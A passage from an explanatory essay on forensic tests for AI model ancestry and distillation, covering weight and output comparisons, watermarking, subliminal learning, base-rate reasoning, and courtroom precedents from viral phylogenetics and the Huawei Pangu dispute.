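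Memorization was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. In the last checkpoints, it was hard to see in a Pythia model with 70 million weights but still clear in one with a billion. The checks may therefore work better on the much larger models that companies are likely to have disputes over.

### Knowledge cutoffs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest information in its training data. Investigators can estimate the cutoff without the owner's records, but it is a poor guide to when someone copied the model. Developers usually mix text from many years, so a checkpoint from February and one from April of the same run may well have the same cutoff.

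The cutoff is also hard to measure. *Dated Data* (2024) compared how well models predicted successive versions of resources such as Wikipedia. Models often best predicted a version much older than their reported cutoff. Newer collections of web pages contained a lot of old text, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates had left many old versions in place. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used factual questions about different periods to estimate a cutoff of September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI had declared July 2024, and the model, when asked, gave September 2021.

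Missing knowledge is therefore weak evidence of an early copy. Knowledge of a recent event is more useful, because it sets an earliest date for the end of training. If a company says it finished its model in August, but the model can describe unpredictable events from November without searching the web, somebody must have trained it after those events. The copier could have done that training, so the knowledge doesn't show when they took the original weights.

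## Can a distilled model be traced to its teacher?

A clock based on weights requires two models that once had the same weights, which is usually not true of a distilled student and its teacher. The student's weights all come from its own base model, and the teacher's text only affects how training changes them.

Ritch measured a small set of distilled models with both the Spanner distance and PhyloLM, the method that compares outputs. These are the median distances:

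| Pair | Spanner (weights) | PhyloLM (outputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Student and its own base | 0.478 | 0.523 |
| Student and teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Base and teacher | 1.568 | 0.796 |

A student's weights are as far from its teacher's as unrelated models' weights are from each other (a distance of 1.568). Only four of the teachers had public weights, but more pairs would probably give the same result. The exceptions are models such as Llama 3.2-1B, whose weight ancestor is in the same family as its teacher.

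The students' distance from their bases is 0.478, more than three times that of ordinary fine-tunes (0.141). A clock could try to convert this distance into an amount of training, but it doesn't show where the training text came from.

The PhyloLM column is more surprising, because the students' outputs were no closer to the teachers' than the base models' outputs had been. This suggests that overall resemblance is a poor way to find a teacher. It doesn't show that distillation makes models less alike, because there were only seven teachers and the uncertainty is very wide.

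Distillation resembles cultural learning more than horizontal gene transfer, in which a physical copy of DNA moves between species and biologists can line it up with the original. A child adopted from abroad grows up with the adoptive parents' accent, but a DNA test would identify only the biological parents. Similarly, a distilled model learns from its teacher's outputs without copying its weights, so tracing the teacher requires examining the distilled model's own outputs.

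### Comparing a student with its earlier self

A student model's style can still differ from its teacher's. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained simple classifiers to tell which of two models had written an answer. For three teacher-student pairs, the classifiers were right 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most pairs of ordinary Llama models were harder to tell apart than any of these three.

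A better approach is to look at what changed during the student's training. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the suspect from before the alleged distillation. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and calculate for each answer $y$

$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

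where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the reference and the suspect. The score is high if the suspect has become much better at predicting that teacher's answers.

Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.6 on teacher A's answers and 0.5 on teacher B's, while the reference's losses are 1.0 and 0.55. The suspect has improved on the reference by 0.4 on A's answers and by only 0.05 on B's, so the score correctly identifies A as the teacher. The suspect's loss is lower on B's answers because they were easy to predict all along.

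Rawat and colleagues distilled 19 small students from three teachers, then tested this on them with a fourth model as a decoy and prompts different from those used in training. The score identified the right teacher for all 19, while the suspect's loss alone identified it for only two. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 from among ten candidates as the teacher of all seven published models known to have learned from its outputs.

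These experiments assume that the true teacher is among the candidates. To decide whether any candidate is the teacher, Rawat and colleagues check whether the best one leads the second-best by more than a threshold. They set the threshold using students with known teachers, in two ways:

| Students used to set the threshold | Teacher detected | False accusation when the true teacher was removed |
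|---|---|---|
| Included other students of the same teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Included no students of that teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The first row looks safe, but zero errors in 19 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The second row applies to an investigator dealing with a new teacher, and there the test identified the wrong model for about a quarter of the students. The size of the signal depends heavily on the teacher. The test detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't.

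The test also needs text that includes the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven published models fell from 100% to zero. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so this is a bigger obstacle for outsiders than for the teacher's owner, who can generate the full text. Special instructions can also make the test less accurate. With one unusual prompt format, the method identified the teacher for only two of four students. Adding examples of the student's own answers to the prompts raised that to three.

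A teacher is sometimes easier to trace because its outputs have an unusual feature. OpenAI's o1, for example, uses unusual Unicode characters more often than most models. Rawat and colleagues replaced these characters in o1's answers with plain codes and measured the rise in each model's loss relative to its reference. The rise was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students trained on o1's outputs and at most 0.037 for nine controls. It was still statistically significant for three of the controls, so an investigator would have to consider the size of the effect as well as its p-value.

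### Calibrating with shadow models

Rawat and colleagues' threshold depends on which students are available. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) instead trained their own comparison models, called shadow models. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning written by Qwen2.5-7B and another 50 on reference answers to questions from the same set. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions.

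For each question $i$, they fit one bell curve to the scores of the distilled shadows and another to those of the independent shadows. The evidence from the suspect's score $g_i$ is

$$\lambda_i = \log \frac{p(g_i \mid \text{distilled})}{p(g_i \mid \text{independent})}$$

and the test adds up $\lambda_i$ over all the questions. A single question is weak evidence, with an AUROC of only 0.67. The total over 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly. At a significance level of 0.02, the test detected every distilled suspect (a true positive rate of 1.0) and cleared every independent one.

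The p-value is the share of models, among the suspect and the independent shadows, that score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 shadows, it can't go below 1/51, or just under 0.02. A p-value of 0.001 would take about 1,000 shadows, and each would cost far more to train if the suspect were a large commercial model.

The test got its perfect score under favourable conditions, with one teacher, suspects trained by the same procedure as the shadows, and test questions taken from the suspects' own training data. A company could meet the last condition if it had logs of the suspect's queries. A more serious gap is that none of the independent models had learned from another model's reasoning. A student of some other teacher might also predict Qwen's reasoning better than those independent models do, and the experiment doesn't show whether the test would mistake it for a student of Qwen.

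Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal. The suspect models trained on these paraphrases fell between the two groups, but the test still flagged all of them at a significance level of 0.05.

If the suspected student's weights are public, an investigator can also use them to design the test inputs. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models. The method generates artificial images that the student classifies with high confidence, runs each candidate teacher on them, and picks the teacher whose outputs best match the student's. It requires query access to the teachers, but not their weights or the training data.

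With 100 images, the method identified the right teacher 87% to 89% of the time among four candidates on a set of small images, and 75% to 79% of the time among three on ImageNet. For ten published image generators, it was always right with 50 or more inputs. Judging a single teacher-student pair was harder. The test classified about 86% of 30 such pairs correctly, but always answering "not distilled" would have been correct for about 67%, because the student had been distilled from the teacher in only ten of them.

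Shi and colleagues trained their students partly on correct labels and partly on the teacher's answers, and varied the weight given to each. When the teacher's answers had less than half the weight, a student could look as close to an independently trained model as to its teacher. Shi and colleagues leave language models for future work.

### Signals planted in the teacher's text

All of these tests have to separate the teacher's influence from similarities that models acquire in other ways. A teacher's owner can avoid much of this problem by planting a secret pattern, called a watermark, in the teacher's outputs.

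Before each new token, one common watermarking scheme uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The teacher slightly favours green tokens, and a student trained on its text learns some of the same preference. Because the key is random, a model that was never trained on the watermarked text should choose green tokens half the time, whatever else it was trained on.

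If a fraction $g$ of the suspect's tokens are green in $n$ distinct contexts, the p-value is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

when $g$ is above 0.5. With 10,000 contexts, 51% green tokens give 0.14, which is weak evidence, but 52% give 0.0003.

The drawback is that favouring green tokens can make the teacher's answers worse. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to choose changes that a student will learn more easily. They run a small stand-in for the unknown student alongside the teacher, and change the teacher's preference for each token $t$ in proportion to

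$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \text{ is green}] - L)$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that the stand-in gives to the token, $L$ is the total probability that it gives to green tokens, and the indicator is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest. Say the stand-in gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a red one 0.3. Then $L$ is 0.7 and the changes are $+0.18$, $+0.03$ and $-0.21$. An ordinary watermark would boost both green tokens equally, including the unlikely one, which is more likely to spoil the answer.

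On school maths problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 with no change in the teacher's accuracy, though 0.01 would still be weak evidence for a public accusation. The method also worked when the student and the stand-in came from different model families. Xu and colleagues expect providers to use it only on customers they already suspect, so a student might learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked text. The signal weakened as the share of marked text fell.

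Other watermarks leave the average probabilities of tokens unchanged and use the key only to settle the random choice between them. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, designed a test for students of such teachers. It needs only the suspect's text:

1. The teacher's owner generates answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys.
2. For each key, a program calculates the average gradient that those answers would produce in a small fixed model, meaning the direction in which they would push its weights. It does the same for the suspect's answers.
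3. The program removes the directions that are common among unmarked models, then ranks the keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's.

If the suspect is unrelated to the real key, that key is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. As with shuffling neurons, comparing the real key with random alternatives makes the p-value valid without assumptions about the suspect's training data.

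Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students with 24 architectures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them with a one-token watermark window and 45% with a three-token window. An earlier method that counts marked tokens detected 29% and 1.3%. Chang and colleagues also trained 50 control students on unmarked answers from the same teacher, and the test flagged none. The test therefore detects the watermark, so it would miss any distillation done before the owner began watermarking. They note that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026.

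The investigator has to ask about the right subject. The 100 students in this table were all distilled on the same set of maths problems. The table shows how many of them the test detected with a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Prompts used for the test | Students detected |
|---|---|
| Same set of maths problems (new questions) | 83% |
| Competition maths | 38% |
| School maths | 10% |
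| Programming | 4% |
| General chat | 1% |

After Chang and colleagues trained marked students further on clean reasoning text, the test detected only 1% of them, even with the easier one-token window, and the students' accuracy on school maths rose by 4.8 percentage points. This weakens their argument that evading the test means giving up the abilities the copier wanted, which they base on the test mostly missing students that failed to learn the task. Reinforcement learning left the students detectable. Traces also remained in the weights after the clean training, but the method that found them used the student's original distillation data.

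This kind of watermark can help distinguish a distilled model from a stolen copy. The program that chooses the teacher's tokens adds the mark, so someone who steals the weights and runs them with an ordinary program produces unmarked text. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) puts the mark in the weights instead. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The owner trains a few secret experts to favour green tokens. To test a text, the owner runs it through the original model to see where those experts would have been active, then looks for extra green tokens at those points.

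This mark survives both theft and distillation. The test detected 79% to 81% of text from students distilled from a marked model. But the owner would then need other evidence to tell whether a suspect model that tests positive is a copy or a student.

### Subliminal learning

Owners may not always need to plant a signal in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then chose cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before.

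The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights are $\theta + \Delta$, where $\theta$ are the student's weights and $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

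$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

so imitating the teacher on any subject can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different too, and the argument no longer works.

This could in principle serve as an ancestry test. A company would give its own model an odd preference, generate number sequences with it, fine-tune the suspect model on them, and see whether the preference appears. A positive result would suggest that both models came from the same initial weights, so it would be evidence of weight descent and not of distillation, even though the test uses a teacher and a student. The company would need permission to fine-tune the suspect but not access to its weights, since some developers sell fine-tuning as a service.

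Later work makes the test look unreliable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the strength of the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. These results are consistent with the calculation, which gives the direction of one tiny step but not how much a trait will change over a whole training run.

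The effect also depended on the prompt. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only if the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) as the training. With no system prompt, the share was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in Llama 3.1, even though teacher and student shared their weights. A negative result would therefore be almost no evidence that a model wasn't distilled from the suspected teacher. A positive result might be stronger evidence, but no one has measured the error rates of using the effect to identify a teacher, and anyone with the weights could compare neurons instead.

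Looking for a teacher's hidden traits in a suspected student is even less promising, because a rival that distils a commercial model usually starts from a different base. Cloud and colleagues mostly found no transfer when the bases differed.

### Several teachers and second-hand text

Rawat and colleagues assume that each student had at most one teacher. But developers often use several, and one of the published models the group examined had learned programming from the outputs of multiple reasoning models. In such cases, a method that compares the best candidate with the second-best can fail. If two real teachers both have high scores, the gap between them is small, as it would be between the top two candidates if the student had no teacher.

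Teachers may also have learned from one another. Suppose model B learned from A, and C learned from B. C may have become better at predicting A's answers even though its developer never used A. If B isn't among the candidates, A could rank first among C's possible teachers. Rawat and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they applied their method to models with unknown histories. DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, while an earlier QwQ model was among the best matches for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers treat these results as preliminary.

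Watermarks help identify the original source, since the green tokens depend on A's key, but they don't show how the marked text reached the suspect model. A positive result would mean that text with A's mark influenced the suspect, perhaps through B or through a public dataset that somebody else collected.

Public web pages now contain a lot of text written by chatbots. A model trained on recent pages could therefore be better than its predecessor at predicting a popular chatbot's answers, even if nobody meant to distil the chatbot. Such accidental exposure is a more plausible explanation for a positive result when the test is very sensitive. Rawat and colleagues' score identified the right teacher after a student had trained on just 32 examples. But those examples were the only text in the student's fine-tuning, and the same number scattered through trillions of tokens would surely have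 much less effect.

Chang and colleagues' test was much less sensitive. With a three-token window, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's fine-tuning data carried the mark, and detected more than 90% of students when 75% did. A few marked web pages are therefore unlikely to trigger it. With either test, researchers could check for accidental exposure by including control models trained on equally recent web pages by developers known not to have used the teacher, though such models may be hard to find.

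### How much distillation, and when?

The strength of a signal doesn't directly show how much of the teacher's output a student used. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, detection rose with the marked share of the data, but also with the rank of the LoRA adapter. With the same number of training examples, the share of students detected rose from 16% at rank 16 to 100% at rank 512. A weak signal could therefore mean little distillation or a small adapter, much as a short genetic distance could mean a recent split or slow mutation. Rawat and colleagues' score also depends heavily on the choice of teacher.

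If the student's training recipe were known, an investigator could train test students on different amounts of the teacher's text and see which one matched the suspect model. This would be a calibration in the biologist's sense, and none of these studies includes one. Even with this calibration, later training on clean text could make a heavily distilled student look like a lightly distilled one.

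It is easier to bound the date of distillation using release dates than to measure it. A student can't learn from a teacher that doesn't exist yet, and its training must finish before its release. QwQ-32B-Preview came out in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. If QwQ-32B learned from DeepSeek-R1's published outputs, that training happened between January and March. This estimate comes entirely from the release dates, and the test only addresses whether QwQ-32B learned from those outputs.

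Watermarks might narrow the range. A provider could change its key every month and later test a suspect against each of the old keys. A match with the March key would show that the student learned from text generated in March, so that training must have happened in March or later. But if a developer collected text evenly over a year, only about 8% of it would carry each key's watermark, which is below the level at which Chang and colleagues' test worked. Dating by watermark would be most useful for short, intensive collection campaigns, but for those the provider's query logs would give the day, if they can be tied to the suspect.

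## How much does this evidence prove in a real dispute?

Courts have weighed evidence about viral ancestry since the 1990s, in cases where one person may have infected another. HIV and hepatitis C evolve so quickly that samples from two people rarely match exactly, even if one infected the other. Experts therefore compare the viruses on a family tree instead of looking for an exact match as they would with human DNA.

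### Dating infections in Valencia

In February 1998, health officials in Valencia, Spain, found several cases of hepatitis C among people who had undergone minor surgery at the same private hospital. Of the first 197 cases they examined, 184 shared an anaesthetist. The authorities asked a group of evolutionary biologists to work out which patients he had infected, and when.

In *Molecular evolution in court*, González-Candelas, Bracho and colleagues (2013) compared viruses from 322 patients with the anaesthetist's own and with viruses from 44 controls, infected people in Valencia with no known link to the outbreak. They needed the controls to know how similar two unrelated infections in the city would usually be.

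The investigators first compared a stretch of the genome that changes slowly. There, 150 patients had a virus identical to the anaesthetist's, but some of the other patients' viruses differed from his by as much as the controls' did. A faster-changing region separated the groups much better. In the tree built from that region, 274 patients were on the anaesthetist's side of a well-supported branch, and 47 were on the other side with the controls.

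For each patient, the biologists then calculated a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the genetic data if the patient belonged to the outbreak, divided by its probability if the infection came from elsewhere. To calculate the second probability, they moved the patient's viruses to the controls' side of the tree, at the point most favourable to the accused. A court can combine the ratio with the rest of the evidence:

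$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before the test}$$

The odds before the test come from evidence such as hospital records, and they are for the court to judge, not the geneticist.

The ratios for the 274 patients ranged from 1.05 to about $10^{95}$. A ratio of 1.05 would raise a probability of 50% to only 51%. For 240 patients the ratio was above 100,000, enough to raise a probability of 1% to 99.9%. The highest ratio is too high to take literally, because the calculation assumes that the model of evolution is correct and that nobody mixed up two samples. But the ratios were still useful because they showed how weak the evidence was for some patients, while the tree alone put all 274 in the same group.

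The court convicted the anaesthetist of infecting 275 patients. It dropped another 47 who had seemed to belong to the outbreak but whose viruses grouped with the controls. Without the controls, he would have been falsely accused of infecting those patients too.

The biologists also dated each infection with a relaxed molecular clock. They calibrated it with 24 patients who had met the anaesthetist only once, on a known date, and had tested negative before that date and positive after it. For 65% of the patients, the clock's 95% interval included the date the prosecution considered most likely, based on documents and testimony. If the clock and the prosecution's dates were both reliable, that share should have been about 95%.

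Most of the mismatches were among the oldest and the most recent infections. The earliest calibration was from March 1995, but the outbreak seems to have begun in the late 1980s. The clock also dates the common ancestor of two viruses, which can be older than the infection, just as two gene copies can diverge before the populations that carry them do. Vandamme and Pybus (2013), in *Viral phylogeny in court*, knew of no earlier criminal trial that had used such dates, and they called for more tests of the method on cases with a known history.

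They also explain that the tree couldn't rule out other routes of infection. Two people's viruses can be closely related because an unsampled third person infected them both, or passed the virus from one to the other. The anaesthetist could also have caught the virus from one of his patients before infecting the rest. Adding controls reduces the first problem, but this case had far fewer controls than possible victims. The case against him therefore depended heavily on hospital records and interviews.

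### An HIV case in Louisiana

In *State v. Schmidt* (2000), the Louisiana Court of Appeal reviewed the case of a doctor whom a jury had convicted of attempted murder. The prosecution said he had injected his former lover with blood from one of his patients, who had HIV. Its expert found that the woman's virus and the patient's were significantly related, first compared with controls from Houston and then with controls from Lafayette, where she worked.

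The defence objected that the Lafayette controls should have been more like the woman and the patient, with similar risk factors and infections from around 1994. The objection is good in principle, and it also applies to tests of AI models that use poorly chosen controls.

The prosecution's expert testified that his genetic analysis could not establish direct transmission. The prosecution used it only to show that the patient could not be ruled out as the source. The other evidence included the woman's testimony about the injection and a notebook recording that the doctor's office had drawn the patient's blood the same day. The Louisiana Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and treated the genetic analysis as one more piece of circumstantial evidence.

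The *Expert consensus statement on the science of HIV* supports this limited use. It concludes that a phylogenetic tree can be compatible with the accusation that one person infected another but can't prove it, and that the accused can be cleared if the two people's viruses are unrelated.

Experts can sometimes infer the direction of infection if they sequence many viruses from each person. If the recipient's viruses all fall within one part of the source's family tree, the virus probably passed from the source to the recipient, perhaps through other people. According to *Molecular source attribution*, one gene in the Louisiana case showed this pattern, but a second gene was inconclusive. In a study of 33 couples where researchers knew who had been infected first, the method got the direction wrong in 13% to 21% of cases. A later study with more complete genomes reduced the error rate to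 3.1%.

In two other American cases, the researchers didn't know which samples came from the defendant. Toups and Brown report in *Evolution in the Courtroom* that the person identified from the tree as the source was the defendant both times. Investigators of models could easily take the same precaution by having someone else rename the files and mix the suspect model with controls, so that the person running the test couldn't favour the expected answer.

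### Huawei and the Pangu model

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the model Pangu Pro MoE. A few days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the company of making it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training it further.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) presents the group's evidence. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer for each of the four types of attention matrix, which gives four curves per model. They then rescaled the curves to the same average and spread and measured the correlation between the two models' curves. It averaged 0.927, while most pairs among twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that a model known to be upcycled had curves similar to its parent's.

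This method does test whether one model's weights descend from another's, and a similar statistic did fairly well in the benchmark that also tested AWM and HuRef. But Pangu's correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it seems. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues describe as natural variation among models that share training methods. Pangu's is not much higher, so a similar training recipe could explain it.

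The curves also tend to follow trends from the first layer to the last. If the weights in two unrelated models both became steadily more spread out in later layers, the correlation between their curves would be close to 1. An ordinary p-value doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if every layer were an independent observation. For two 48-layer models with a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.0003, even though 0.5 is typical of the pairs in the paper. Yoon and colleagues call the chance of such a match between independent models "extremely low", but they would need many more comparable controls to estimate it.

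The accusers also had evidence from Huawei's released code, which contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025). This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can use borrowed code with weights trained from scratch.

Huawei responded to both points. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, 2025, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*), and acknowledged drawing on other open-source code (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Using that code would explain the copyright notice, but Huawei's denial isn't a test of the weights either.

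The original analysis later disappeared from GitHub, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports, though an archived copy survived. Its removal doesn't show that it was wrong, and these exchanges didn't settle the question. Alibaba could have produced better evidence by testing Pangu's public weights against the order of its own training data, and Huawei could have let an outsider examine checkpoints from the beginning of its training run.

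### Evidence in distillation disputes

Comparing weights would not resolve most disputes about distillation, because a student model normally has none of its teacher's weights. This includes the disputes over US agencies' 2026 accusations against six China-based firms.

The owner of a commercial model may have account records showing that a customer collected millions of the model's answers, but the customer might have used them to evaluate a product instead of training one. Tests of the suspected student can show that the teacher's text probably influenced it, but not how the developer got that text. The two kinds of evidence are much stronger together, especially if the student is best at predicting the teacher's answers on the subjects that the customer asked about.

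### The base-rate problem

Ritch's harder test of the Spanner distance counted undocumented pairs from the same lab as unrelated. In that test, Spanner detected 94% of parent-child pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. The probability that a model flagged by such a test is a descendant can be far from both 94% and 99%.

Suppose an investigator compares one company's model with 1,000 others, of which one is a true descendant. The test will probably flag that one. It will also flag about 1% of the 999 unrelated models, or ten of them. The probability that a flagged model is a true descendant is therefore

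$$\frac{0.94 \times 1}{0.94 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 999} \approx 0.086$$

or about 9%. The test is still informative, because it has raised the probability from 0.1% to 9%. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is $0.94/0.01 = 94$. For a negative result it is $0.06/0.99$, or about 0.06. The table shows what these ratios imply for different starting probabilities.

| Probability of descent before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
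|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.006% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 6% |

The same positive result could justify an accusation in the table's last row but only a closer look in the first. An investigator with independent evidence, such as a former employee's testimony, may reasonably start near the bottom. But if the company became a suspect only because its model answered questions in a similar way, that similarity has already raised the starting probability, so a test that measures it again adds little.

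A likelihood ratio of 94 is also an average over all positive results. A distance of 0.1 is far stronger evidence than one that barely passes the threshold. The ratios in the Valencia case varied in the same way, from near 1 for some patients to extremely large for others. A ratio calculated for the measured distance would be better, but it requires enough related and unrelated pairs to estimate how common each distance is in each group.

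Combining two tests can strengthen the evidence. Under the same conditions, PhyloLM, which compares outputs, detected 61.5% of the parent-child pairs at a 1% false positive rate, a likelihood ratio of about 62. If the two tests made independent errors, a model flagged by both would have a combined ratio of about 5,800, and its probability of being a descendant would rise from 9% to 85%. The true probability is probably lower, because the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Even among pairs with Spanner distances of at least 1.5, most of which are unrelated, Ritch found a rank correlation of 0.33 between the two measures.

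Neuron matching or the owner's training order can provide an exact p-value of $10^{-8}$, which is much stronger evidence than a match from a test with a 1% false-positive rate. If the investigator flags only models with p-values that small, the expected number of false matches among 999 unrelated models is about 0.00001 instead of 10. Hugging Face had 441,895 models tagged for text generation in November 2026. If all of them were unrelated to the company's model, a 1% false-positive rate would give about 4,400 false matches, but a threshold of $10^{-8}$ would probably give none.

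The p-value of one in 100 million covers coincidence but not human error, so it isn't the probability that the accused is innocent. Suppose that one of 1,000 candidates is really descended from the company's model, and that each test has a one in 1,000 chance of somebody accidentally testing the company's own model in place of the suspect's. We would then expect about one false match from this mistake alone, so a match would be only about 50% likely to be real. A second team can reduce this risk by downloading the suspect model again and repeating the test. The Louisiana prosecutors took a similar precaution by having another laboratory sequence the viruses separately to check for contamination.

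Researchers have not shown that most ancestry tests withstand deliberate concealment, so a negative result is weaker evidence that the model is unrelated if the suspect had a reason to hide its origin.

### Auditing the labels on Hugging Face

The base-rate problem also affects checks of ancestry that a developer has openly declared. Ritch audited 101 parent labels on Hugging Face, and Spanner contradicted two of them, the labels for a version of Google's Gemma 2 2B and a half-size Llama 3.2 model.

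The two contradictions among the 101 labels are good reasons to investigate those models, but they aren't evidence that false labels are common. Spanner missed between one and five of the 83 documented parent-child pairs, depending on which unrelated pairs set the threshold. At those rates, it would contradict about one to six of the 101 labels even if all of them were true. Ritch also didn't choose the models at random, so the audit can't give an error rate for the whole site.

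The discrepancies are more convincing when a model was much closer to some other model than to its listed parent. For example, Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil was at a distance of 0.062 from its listed parent but only 0.004 from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. Compared directly, its weights also differed more from the listed parent's (1.3%) than from those of Alibaba's model (0.1%). The uploader may have named the wrong parent. The listed parent could also be the child, since Spanner can't show the direction of descent.

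The pruned model that listed Qwen3-1.7B-Base as its parent turned out to be an exact copy of a model without "Base" in its name. An exact copy can be identified without a likelihood ratio, but this case shows that a model's name can be misleading.

In most of these cases the declared family was right, and only the model's position within it was doubtful. That position could still matter to an investigator trying to date a split or trace a security flaw. It would matter less in a dispute over permission if the same licence covered both possible parents.

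### From descent to theft

Proof of descent may not settle the most important question in a dispute. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5-14B for anyone to download, so even conclusive proof that Pangu descended from it would not show that Huawei stole anything. The dispute would be about whether Huawei had complied with the licence and been honest about how it made the model.

Two companies may also have started from the same public model, just as a third person may have infected both the accuser and the accused in an HIV case. With models, investigators can often distinguish this from copying, because the public model is available. They can subtract its weights from those of both companies' models and compare the differences. If the accused copied the accuser's version, its changes from the public model should include many of the accuser's changes.

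Some overlap can also arise without copying, as it did between the two Granite 3.3 siblings trained with the same recipe. The investigator would therefore need control models that other developers had built from the same public model using similar training.

A model descended from unpublished weights is better evidence of wrongdoing, but not necessarily by the company that has the model. Miqu-70B, for example, had leaked from Mistral before other people built on it. A test could correctly match their models to Mistral's unpublished weights, even though they had only downloaded a leaked file. To identify the leaker, an investigator would need evidence from outside the weights, such as access logs, messages or the date when the file first appeared online.
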